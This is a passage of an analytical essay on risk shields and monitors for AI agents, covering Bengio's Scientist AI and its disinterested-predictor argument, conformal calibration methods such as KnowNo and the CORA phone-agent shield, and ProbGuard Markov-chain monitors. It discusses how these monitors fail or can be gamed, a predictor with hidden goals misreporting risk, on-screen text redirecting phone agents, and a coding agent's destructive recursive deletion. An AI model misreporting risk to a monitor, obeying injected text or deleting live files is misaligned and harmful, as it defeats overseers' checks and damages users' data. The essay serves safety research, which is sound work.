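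Even the cheating shield allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull, since a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% risk of an explosion per episode. With small limits it allowed almost none. The shield based on the average had no explosions at small limits and frequent ones at larger limits, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating shield. The shield that used α rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the shield based on the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The cautious theory from the i.i.d. case, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as restrictive as a small α.

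With 1,024 equally probable theories, the proof guarantees something only if α is below about 0.001. In a separate test without blocking, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the proof requires. But when α was large, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%. It did well overall because of the safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

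The experiment gives only weak support for preferring the cautious rules to the average, because they increased safety but eliminated most of the reward. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The true theory was always in the set, harm had an exact definition, and there were few enough theories for a computer to go through them all.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

No real computer can list all the theories, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior. An ordinary language model could serve as the predictor, as one does in Anthropic's auto mode. Bengio objects that such models learn to imitate people and then to produce answers that people approve of, and may acquire goals of their own in the process. A predictor with goals might misreport a risk to achieve them.

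*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would compute the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk exceeded what people had decided to tolerate. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the model closer to that solution.

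*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal argument. The first step, which the paper calls contextualization, is to prepare the data so that every record is either a fact, such as a measurement or the output of a computation, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. If a text file on the user's computer contains the claim that a folder is safe to delete, the record is that somebody wrote this claim. The predictor separately estimates from all the evidence whether the folder is safe.

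The predictor is trained to match the posterior given a prior and this fixed dataset, and its training loss is zero only if it does so on every question. For difficult questions, a second model called the Explainer can propose relevant intermediate statements, such as "the folder contains junctions." The predictor then estimates how likely these statements are to be true and averages over the possibilities.

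A predictor is "disinterested" if its developers do not reward it, or choose among its saved versions, based on what its answers cause after deployment. They may add observed outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, but only as evidence. Without this restriction, a shield's guard could be rewarded for keeping users satisfied and learn to give low risk estimates wherever false alarms annoy people.

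Formally, the restriction is a symmetry condition. If two futures are equally probable under the prior, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down a line one step at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore excludes many hidden goals, but not all.

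### A limit on added risk

The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

excess = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The system withholds the answer when the excess reaches a threshold θ. For an agent, withholding an action would mean falling back on a safe alternative, such as doing nothing. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs a flaw, interrupts an essential service or introduces another weakness, and a separate layer would compare these estimates with fixed limits before allowing the patch.

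With θ = 0.69, the guardrail blocks any action that at least doubles the odds of harm. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the agent does nothing and 1.3% if it runs the clean-up script. The odds rise about 13-fold, so the guardrail blocks the script. If another action raises the risk from 10% to 12%, the odds rise by only 23%, so the guardrail allows it, even though it adds more risk than the script does (2 percentage points rather than 1.2).

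The rule therefore closely resembles the δ-shield, which also compares an action's risk with that of a safer course. For small risks, θ = 0.69 is almost the same as δ = 0.5. The new rule avoids the δ-shield's tendency to block every risky action when a riskless one exists, because it replaces probabilities very close to zero with a small positive minimum. But it does not limit absolute risk. It also relies on withholding being the conservative choice, which may not be true for an agent halfway through moving a database. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

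Limiting the risk of each action may not limit the risk of a whole run. Fifty actions that each raise the odds of harm by 10% would all pass the per-action limit, but if the increases compound, the odds rise 117-fold. The paper sets a second limit for the whole deployment and assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would stay within it. For a particular system, a developer would still have to show how the per-action limit keeps total risk within the deployment limit, for instance with a running risk budget.

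### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose deployment behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof is only a few lines long, so the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small.

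Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that rewards harm.

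The calculation is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is doubtful enough to weaken the intuition, because one network produces all the estimates and a single misconception could cause thousands of errors at once. Experiments that find many dangerous predictors with similar losses could show that *R* is larger than claimed, but a failure to find them would not show that *R* is small.

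A more basic difficulty for coding agents is that one wrong risk estimate for a single recursive delete can be enough to cause an accident. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. The Claude Code incident did not require a hidden goal in any risk predictor, so even a very small *C* × *R* would be little evidence about the chance of another such accident.

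### How much calibration the argument assumes

The theorem also measures safety against the posterior instead of the true world. Suppose the exact posterior gives a deletion a low risk because the training data contain nothing about junctions. A predictor that reproduces this estimate counts as safe even if the deletion destroys files it shouldn't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

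The paper also provides no algorithm for contextualization, only requirements that one must satisfy. This is a large gap because the plan does not start from an existing language model, so somebody would first have to convert an enormous body of text into correctly labelled facts and communication acts. As an interim experiment, the paper suggests fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data and checking whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

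Its main result on calibration is that confident errors become rare as training continues. At a tolerance of 2%, for example, a confident error is a risk estimate below 1% when the posterior is above 2%. The proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives in deployment. Every such error involves a gap of more than one percentage point, so the share of these errors must vanish too. The proof therefore assumes nearly all the calibration it establishes, and it doesn't show how much computation is needed to reach a given accuracy.

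When harm is rare, even a predictor with a low error rate could be wrong about every dangerous action. The assumption also depends on which questions arise in deployment, and an agent that seeks out the predictor's errors would change those questions.

The paper handles the remaining error with a safety margin. If the limit is 1% and a developer knows that the predictor is within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, the shield can block every action with a predicted risk above 0.7%. If the error may be as large as one percentage point, the margin equals the limit and the shield must block every action. The developer can't measure this error directly, because computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible. Comparing predictions with recorded outcomes would instead measure how well they match actual harm, which is more useful for a shield, but it requires labelled cases of harm.

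Judging by its announcements, LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI, has not yet supplied such a test. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to check its own assumptions. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the closest available evidence is the calibration of existing language models.

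## The case for correcting any risk score with conformal calibration

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor whose risk estimates a shield can use without correction. Conformal calibration requires only that the score generally be higher for more dangerous actions, even if its scale is wrong. A developer collects actions whose outcomes people have already labelled, measures how much harm each possible threshold would have allowed, and picks the most permissive threshold that stays within the risk budget.

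The method grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. Two robot planners show how it works.

### A robot among pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, consider a robot crossing a space where people are walking. A neural network forecasts each person's path, but the error in any given forecast is unknown. The planner therefore measures the distance between the forecast and the actual position for each of a set of recorded paths that were not used to train the network. It sorts these errors, largest first, and uses one near the top of the list as the radius of a circle around every new forecast.

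One simulation used 2,000 recordings, lasted 20 time steps, and allowed at most a 5% chance that anybody would leave their circle during the run. Dividing that 5% equally allows 0.25% per step, which makes the radius the 1,996th smallest error. If the new path comes from the same source as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places when ranked with theirs. It can exceed the radius only in the top five places, so the chance of that is at most 5/2,001, just under 0.25%.

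The planner keeps the robot a safe distance outside every circle, so the robot can come too close to somebody only if that person leaves their circle. As long as the planner can find such a route, the whole run is safe with at least 95% probability, however bad the network is. A bad network produces larger circles, which force the robot into detours or leave it with no route.

In the test data, 498 of 500 paths stayed inside their circles. A simulated car at a junction came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, but this test relaxed the method by computing the circles for 30 steps when each run had 60. The proof also assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people walk. The planner in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds a shield from such regions while the robot is moving.

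### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models with a planner called KnowNo. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the planner adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then has to choose the right option, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

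These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right action. For a target of 85%, the planner sets a threshold that the right action's score reaches in slightly more than 85% of these scenarios. In a new scenario, the planner keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

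The right action is then among the remaining options at least 85% of the time, provided the new scenarios resemble the old ones. For tasks with several steps, the planner calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest score that the right action received at any step. The guarantee then applies to the entire task, which is usually what users care about.

In the kitchen tests, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same language model was right in 62%. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

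Ren and colleagues then replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The planner still chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, but it asked for help in 86%. In a multi-step table-sorting task, where the target was 75%, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A robot that asks for help this often is reliable mainly because a person is making the difficult decisions.

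### Conformal risk control

KnowNo limits how often the right action is missing from a list. A shield has to limit harm, which requires the more general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced. It begins with a loss, a number that measures how badly a decision turned out. For a shield with threshold τ, which allows an action if its score is at most τ, the simplest loss is

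loss = 1 if the action is harmful and its score is at most τ; otherwise 0

Raising τ can turn a loss of 0 into 1 but never the reverse, so the loss is monotone. Given *n* labelled calibration actions and a risk budget λ, the method chooses the largest τ for which

(number of harmful calibration actions with scores up to τ + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ λ

The guarantee is that

P(the next action is harmful and the shield allows it) ≤ λ

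To see why, suppose we already knew the outcome of the next action. We could choose the largest threshold that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 actions at or below λ. The theorem assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration actions and the next one could swap places without changing their joint distribution. The next action is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most λ.

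Since we don't know the outcome of the next action, the formula adds 1 to the count, as if that action were harmful and allowed. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one we would have chosen if we had known the outcome. Because the loss is monotone, a lower threshold cannot increase it, so the guarantee still holds.

Here is a small example with 20 calibration actions and a budget of 10%. The 17 harmless actions have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The three harmful ones have scores of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.

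| Threshold τ | Actions allowed | Harmful actions allowed | (Harmful + 1)/21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.35 | 13 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.50 | 16 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.60 | 17 | 2 | 14.3% |
| 0.70 | 18 | 2 | 14.3% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 3 | 19.0% |

The most permissive of these thresholds that meets the budget is 0.50. Without the correction, the shield could have used 0.70, because two harmful actions out of 20 is exactly 10%. With the correction, 20 cases can never support a budget below 1/21.

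The threshold is on the same scale as the predictor's scores, so a threshold of 0.50 doesn't mean that the shield allows a 50% risk. If the developer divided every score by ten, the threshold would become 0.05 and the shield would allow the same 16 actions. The method can therefore use a predictor like C from the first section, which ranked actions well but on the wrong scale. With C's 1,000 actions as calibration data and a budget of 1%, the method blocks all 100 actions that C marked, as it would with the well-calibrated predictor B.

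The guarantee holds on average over both calibration sets and new actions, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that is too permissive. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

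### CORA, a conformal shield for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian receives the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and produces a risk score between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues built the Guardian from an existing phone-agent model and trained it on 1,588 labelled steps, about half of them harmful. They weighted harmful steps three times as heavily as harmless ones. This training will probably make the model overstate the risk in ordinary use, where harm is rarer, so its scores need correcting.

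If the score is at or below the conformal threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the danger and recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider. In one example, the user wants to share a document of passwords through a public link that allows editing, and CORA aborts. In another, the agent is about to press a one-tap purchase button, and CORA asks the user first. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted evidence, a rule Feng and colleagues call Goal-Lock.

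They also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless tasks. In a third of the harmful tasks the user asks for something harmful, in another third text on the screen tries to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent is prone to making a dangerous mistake. In the tests, a language model judged whether each step was harmful. The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, the phone agent it was protecting.

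| Tasks | System | Steps executed | Harmful and executed, share of all steps | Harmful, share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 harmful | AutoGLM alone | 44.4% | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| 150 harmful | With CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% | 5.34% |
| All 300 | AutoGLM alone | 72.2% | 1.79% | 2.48% |
| All 300 | With CORA | 89.7% | 2.19% | 2.44% |

The "goal achievement rate" that Feng and colleagues report is the share of steps executed, so it doesn't measure whether the agent finished its task. They measured task completion on a separate set of 20 harmless tasks, where the agent completed eight with CORA and six in an earlier setting without it. The shield added less than a second to an average step of about 20 seconds. CORA was also much better than AutoGLM alone at choosing the right response to a harmful step, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85% compared with 40%.

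The evidence that the shield reduces harm is much weaker. Harmful executed steps made up a larger share of all steps with the shield than without it. As a share of executed steps, they were somewhat less common with the shield on the harmful tasks, but almost equally common across all 300 tasks. Some of the figures for the harmful tasks must also be wrong, because three of the eight rows in the paper's results show a lower harm rate among executed steps than among all steps, which is impossible.

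On MobileRisk, another benchmark, CORA flagged 76% of harmful cases but also 54% of safe ones. A yes-or-no test with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.61, compared with about 0.59 for AutoGLM alone. CORA therefore caught more harm than AutoGLM alone mostly by flagging more cases.

### What the 5% budget allows

Feng and colleagues chose a budget of 5%. They write that a user who sets the budget to 1% can expect no more than 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful. The theorem does not establish this. It limits the joint rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. The user probably wants to know the conditional rate, which is the share of executed actions that are harmful:

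conditional rate = joint rate / share of actions executed

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the shield allows 200, of which 10 are harmful. The joint rate is 1%, which meets a 1% budget, but 5% of the executed actions are harmful. This gap can grow as the shield blocks more actions. The gap is small for CORA because it executed about 80% to 90% of the steps.

The joint rate also depends on how many harmless actions the agent proposes. In the table, adding the 150 harmless tasks cuts CORA's joint rate from 4.37% to 2.19%, although the shield is no better at recognising harm. If the share of harmful proposals is below the budget, the shield can meet the budget by executing everything. With 999 calibration actions, of which five are harmful, the formula gives (5 + 1)/1,000 = 0.6% for a shield that blocks nothing, so a 1% budget has no effect. On the harmful half of Phone-Harm, AutoGLM's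 rate without any shield was 3.58%, already within the 5% budget.

A low average rate of harm can also hide a few very dangerous decisions. In a test on 1,075 held-out steps, CORA with a fixed threshold of 0.5 executed 85.8% of the steps, and 0.56% of all steps were both executed and harmful. Conformal calibration raised the threshold to 0.952, which increased these figures to 89.95% and 2.42%. The higher threshold let through about 45 more actions, about 20 of them harmful. The rate of executed harmful steps was still well below 5%, but few users would knowingly accept actions with a 44% chance of harm. A shield with a calibrated predictor and a 5% limit on each action would have blocked these extra actions as a group.

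The calibration rule picks the most permissive threshold that meets the budget, so it tends to use the budget up. That makes sense if the user is willing to accept 5% harm in exchange for fewer interruptions, but unused budget is a poor reason to allow actions that the Guardian has already scored as dangerous. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem within a single tool call, where many harmless fields can hide failures in a rare, dangerous one.

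Another of CORA's tests compared the Diagnostician with a simple rule-based substitute. In that test, the same threshold of 0.952 gave a joint rate of 5.67%, above the budget, and the share of steps executed was also higher, at 93.3%. This may be because the Diagnostician sent some blocked actions back for execution. If so, about 35 of the roughly 36 actions it released were harmful. The theorem covers only what the threshold lets through, so a developer would have to calibrate the whole procedure, including what happens after a block.

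The budget also applies to each step. An average episode lasted 110 seconds, or about five steps. If the harmful tasks were about that long, a joint rate of 4.37% per step amounts to roughly one harmful action every four or five episodes.

### Calibrating the harm rate among executed actions

The proof of conformal risk control does not apply when a developer tries to control the conditional rate directly, because lowering the threshold does not always lower that rate. In the example with 20 actions, a threshold of 0.35 allows 13 actions, of which one is harmful, a rate of 7.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.50 adds three harmless actions, and the rate falls to 6.3%. At 0.60 it rises to 11.8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for some non-monotone losses, the standard method can miss its target by almost any amount.

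Angelopoulos (2026) offers a partial solution in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. Applied to a shield, the method gives each action a loss of 1 if it is harmful and allowed, 0 if harmless and allowed, and λ if blocked. The average loss is at most λ exactly when the harm rate among allowed actions is at most λ. The expected loss may still exceed λ by an amount that depends on how much the threshold changes when one calibration case is removed.

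If the scores rank cases well, the error rate crosses the limit at a clear point and the threshold hardly moves. In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs, Angelopoulos estimated the excess at 0.006. Dividing the excess by the share of actions allowed converts it to a harm rate, so a shield with the same excess that allowed only a fifth of actions could be three percentage points over its limit.

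Without an assumption about the ranking, the guarantee is much looser, because with many thresholds to choose from, some will look safe by luck and the method may pick one of them. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove a bound for any loss between 0 and 1. With 100 candidate thresholds and 1,000 calibration cases, the bound allows the expected loss to exceed the target by up to 5.6 percentage points. With 100,000 cases, it still allows an excess of 0.56 points, more than half of a 1% budget.

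Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, reduce this risk by starting from the safest setting and stopping before the first one that fails. In the 20-action example, with a 7% limit and without the correction for the next case, this search would stop at 0.30 and never reach 0.50, where the observed rate is also acceptable. Their guarantee still requires the chosen setting to be stable when one calibration case changes. They also use the method to limit how far a new agent's behaviour may depart from that of an older agent known to be safe, which requires knowing the probability that each agent would take a given action.

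In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) test thresholds continually while a system is in use. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers that its language model releases. The method approves a threshold only once there is enough evidence that the error rate among released answers is below the limit. The number of cases it needs grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples that number. Khosravi and Huo prove that no test can do fundamentally better, so only a better score can bring approval sooner.

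### When the score can't separate harm from harmless actions

The theorem for the joint rate holds even if the score is random. Suppose a fraction *h* of proposed actions are harmful and the score contains no information about which ones. If the shield allows a fraction *c* of actions, the joint rate is *c* × *h*, so apart from the small correction for the next case, a budget of λ requires

*c* ≤ λ / *h*

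Suppose the risk score is useless. If 20% of proposals are harmful and the budget is 1%, the shield must block at least 95% of actions, and 20% of those it allows will still be harmful. If only 0.5% of proposals are harmful, it can allow everything. The guarantee therefore holds only because the shield blocks nearly everything or because harm was already rare, and the executed actions are no safer than the proposed ones.

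Improving the score's inputs can help far more than adjusting the threshold. In CORA's tests with a threshold of 0.7, Goal-Lock reduced the joint rate from 5.58% to 1.30%. Giving the Guardian the proposed action made little difference. After calibration, the joint rate was 2.42% with the action and 2.70% without it, and the share of steps executed was almost the same. This suggests that the Guardian mostly detects dangerous situations and is worse at distinguishing a dangerous action from a safe one on the same screen.

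If the score depends only on the command's text, no threshold can separate the 1,000 folder deletions described earlier. With these commands as calibration data, the formula gives (10 + 1)/1,001, or 1.1%, for a shield that allows everything. The shield therefore allows all 1,000 under a 2% budget, including the ten that destroy live files, and blocks them all under a 1% budget.

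## The case for models learned from recorded runs and explicit rules

A third approach estimates risk without asking a language model how dangerous an action is. A developer either counts how often recorded runs that passed through similar situations ended in harm, or writes rules for what each tool does and derives the risk from them. Anyone can trace the estimate to specific counts or rules, and there is no concern that a language model is deliberately misstating the risk. However, someone has to decide in advance which facts about a situation matter.

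### Counting what the agent did

*ProbGuard* is a monitor that learns its model from an agent's own runs. It is separate from the text-safety predictor of the same name. Haoyu Wang and colleagues first posted it in 2025 as Pro2Guard. In their main example, a household robot puts water on to boil and then gets a second request, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that only detects violations would react when the ten minutes were up, too late to prevent the violation.

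The developer first chooses predicates, statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "the stove is on" or "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of truth values is a state, so *n* predicates give at most 2ⁿ states, and the developer removes the impossible ones. For software agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests predicates such as whether the user has logged in or whether personal data has been exposed.

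The developer then runs the agent many times, turns each log into a sequence of states and counts the moves between them. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a table with the probability of each next state given the current one. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to the stove being on, or 16.85%. To avoid treating a move as impossible just because it never occurred in the logs, Wang and colleagues add one to each count:

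P(next state is *j* | current state is *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number of moves out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of next states the developer considers possible.

A model checker then works out the chance of eventual harm from each state. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it next turns the stove off 70% of the time and leaves the room 30% of the time. Once away, it returns 80% of the time and stays away too long 20% of the time. If turning the stove off ends the danger, then

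risk(in kitchen) = 0.3 × risk(away)

risk(away) = 0.2 + 0.8 × risk(in kitchen)

The solution gives a probability of becoming unsafe of 7.9% when the robot is in the kitchen and 26.3% when it is elsewhere. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, and with θ = 0.7, it would wait until the limit had passed.

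The chain assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, which is more realistic than the δ-shield's assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. But the chain contains no actions, and the algorithm evaluates the agent's current state, so two different actions proposed in the same state get the same estimate unless a predicate records the proposed action.

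### Household robots and simulated cars

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They recorded 30 runs of each task to build the monitor's chain. When the monitor intervened, it either stopped the run or added a warning with the rule, the current state and the predicted risk to the agent's prompt.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
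| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of baseline task completion. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but kept less than a fifth of baseline task completion. With stopping, at least 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task.

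Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and successful runs add up to 100%, so every run seems to have been either unsafe or successful. If so, stopping at θ = 0.7 prevented 87% of the unsafe runs but also ended 66% of those that would have succeeded. The same calculation across the four thresholds gives an AUROC of roughly 0.63, which is better than chance but similar to the 0.61 of the CORA phone shield on MobileRisk, even though this monitor already had data from 30 runs of each task.

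The warnings did better than most of the stops. They left fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at θ = 0.5. But a monitor that stops nearly every run at θ = 0.9 probably also warns in nearly every run, so part of the benefit may come from reminding the agent of the rule. The experiments did not include a fixed reminder in every prompt, which would have separated this effect from the rest of the benefit.

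The same method worked on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. In simulation, the monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. Raising θ to 0.5 increased the false-alarm rate to 75%. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

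*ProbGuard* describes its probabilities as well calibrated. In one left-turn scenario, the estimated collision risk was 47.15% with a clear road ahead and 56.78% when another vehicle had priority. The increase makes sense, but Wang and colleagues do not compare these estimates with how often the car crashed, and report neither an ECE nor a Brier score. A probability computed from counts can still be miscalibrated if the counts are small or the states are badly chosen.

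### Why 30 runs are not enough

The formal guarantee for a learned chain has the form

P(|estimated − true probability of staying safe| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and colleagues calculated how many recorded runs this would take for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which means an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, and the household models between 530 and about 100,000. They used 30 in both cases and say they aimed to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the models.

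The lowest figure, 185, is what a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires for estimating a single probability:

runs needed = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 30 runs, the same bound allows an error of about 25 percentage points. A developer would need 18,445 runs to reduce the error to one percentage point. Even a model certified at ε = 0.1 would therefore be of little use to somebody with a risk budget of 1%.

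The driving figures are also for a weaker guarantee, which covers only the one property that the monitor checks. A stronger guarantee covers every property that the formal language can express, and it requires that each state be visited at least this many times:

(1.1*B*)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2*m*/δ) × *v*

Here *m* is the number of states. *v* is at most 1/4, and is smaller when the next state is nearly certain. *B* measures how much an error in one transition probability can grow in the final risk estimate. It is between 1 and 481 for the household models and between 10 million and 100 million for the driving models.

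*B* is so large for cars because the monitor records a state ten times a second, and the state almost never changes from one record to the next. Suppose that at each record the car has a probability of 0.00001 of moving to a collision and the same probability of moving to safety. Its eventual risk of a collision is then 50%. If the first probability were 0.00002, the risk would be 67%, so an error of one in 100,000 in that probability changes the risk by 17 percentage points. Because the formula squares *B*, a value of 10 million multiplies the required visits by about 10¹⁴.

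Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the smoothing for cars and used the raw frequencies, which assign zero probability to any move missing from the recordings. Neither method estimates the risk of a rare harm well. Suppose a state occurs once in each of 30 runs and has four possible next states, one of them harmful and never observed. The raw frequencies put the risk of harm at 0%, while smoothing puts it at 1/34, or 2.9%. Thirty runs will most likely contain no harm whether the true risk is 0.01% or 1%, so the estimate depends mainly on the choice of formula.

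### What the states leave out

More recordings would reduce these sampling errors, but they can't correct a bad choice of states. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover predicates that leave out something important.

Its algorithm takes the predicates from the safety rule. This works for the stove, because the rule mentions the stove, the kitchen and the time. But if the rule is that a coding agent must not destroy live files, the only predicate would be whether it has already done so, and the chain would have one state for before the accident and one for after. Every action before the accident would get the same estimate, as with predictor A in the first section. To distinguish between these actions, a developer has to add predicates for the causes of harm, such as whether a folder contains links to files elsewhere. A developer who had thought of links could also simply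 forbid recursive deletion of folders that contain them.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the states from execution logs instead. This could reveal patterns that a developer would miss, but only among facts that the logs contain. For example, if no log records where a folder's links point, no method can learn from the logs that the links' targets matter.

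The chain's risk estimate also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current state. Suppose an agent reaches the state "about to delete a branch" equally often after clear and ambiguous requests, and harm follows in 1% of the clear cases and 19% of the ambiguous ones. The chain's estimate is 10% for both, which is right on average but wrong in each case, like the 1% estimate for the 1,000 folder deletions.

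Developers can add some memory by hand. One traffic rule requires a car to set off within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear, so Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state to show when the deadline has passed. But the car's modeled probability of setting off at the next moment is the same however long it has been waiting, because transitions are still counted without regard to the past.

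*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a model can ignore the states before the current one. It fits one chain in which the next state depends only on the current state, and another in which it also depends on the state before that. It keeps the simpler chain unless the other fits well enough to justify its extra parameters. With eight states plus success and failure, the simpler chain has 72 free parameters and the other has 576, so when there are few runs, the test can favour the simpler chain even if earlier states matter. The test also can't detect the effect of an ambiguous request made 20 steps earlier, because it looks back only one extra state.

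In seven controlled simulations, the simpler chain predicted the share of successful runs at every step to within 5.3 percentage points on data not used to fit it. The results are encouraging, but the paper leaves raw runs from software benchmarks to future work, and the chain predicts whether agents complete their tasks rather than whether they cause harm.

### Rules about uncertain facts

If a developer already knows what a tool does, they can write it as a rule instead of learning it from recorded runs. For example, a copy of a confidential file is confidential however the agent behaves. Rules can also cover the order of actions, or what the agent must do before it finishes. *MENTOR* (2026) compares shields for language-model agents on such features and describes runs in which an agent broke a rule because the shield lacked the relevant feature.

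Exact rules must often be applied to uncertain facts. For example, a rule against emailing confidential files is of limited use if it is unclear which files are confidential. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) observes that the theory of shields assumes an exact check for whether a state is unsafe, whereas monitors for tool-using agents may rely on a classifier that makes mistakes.

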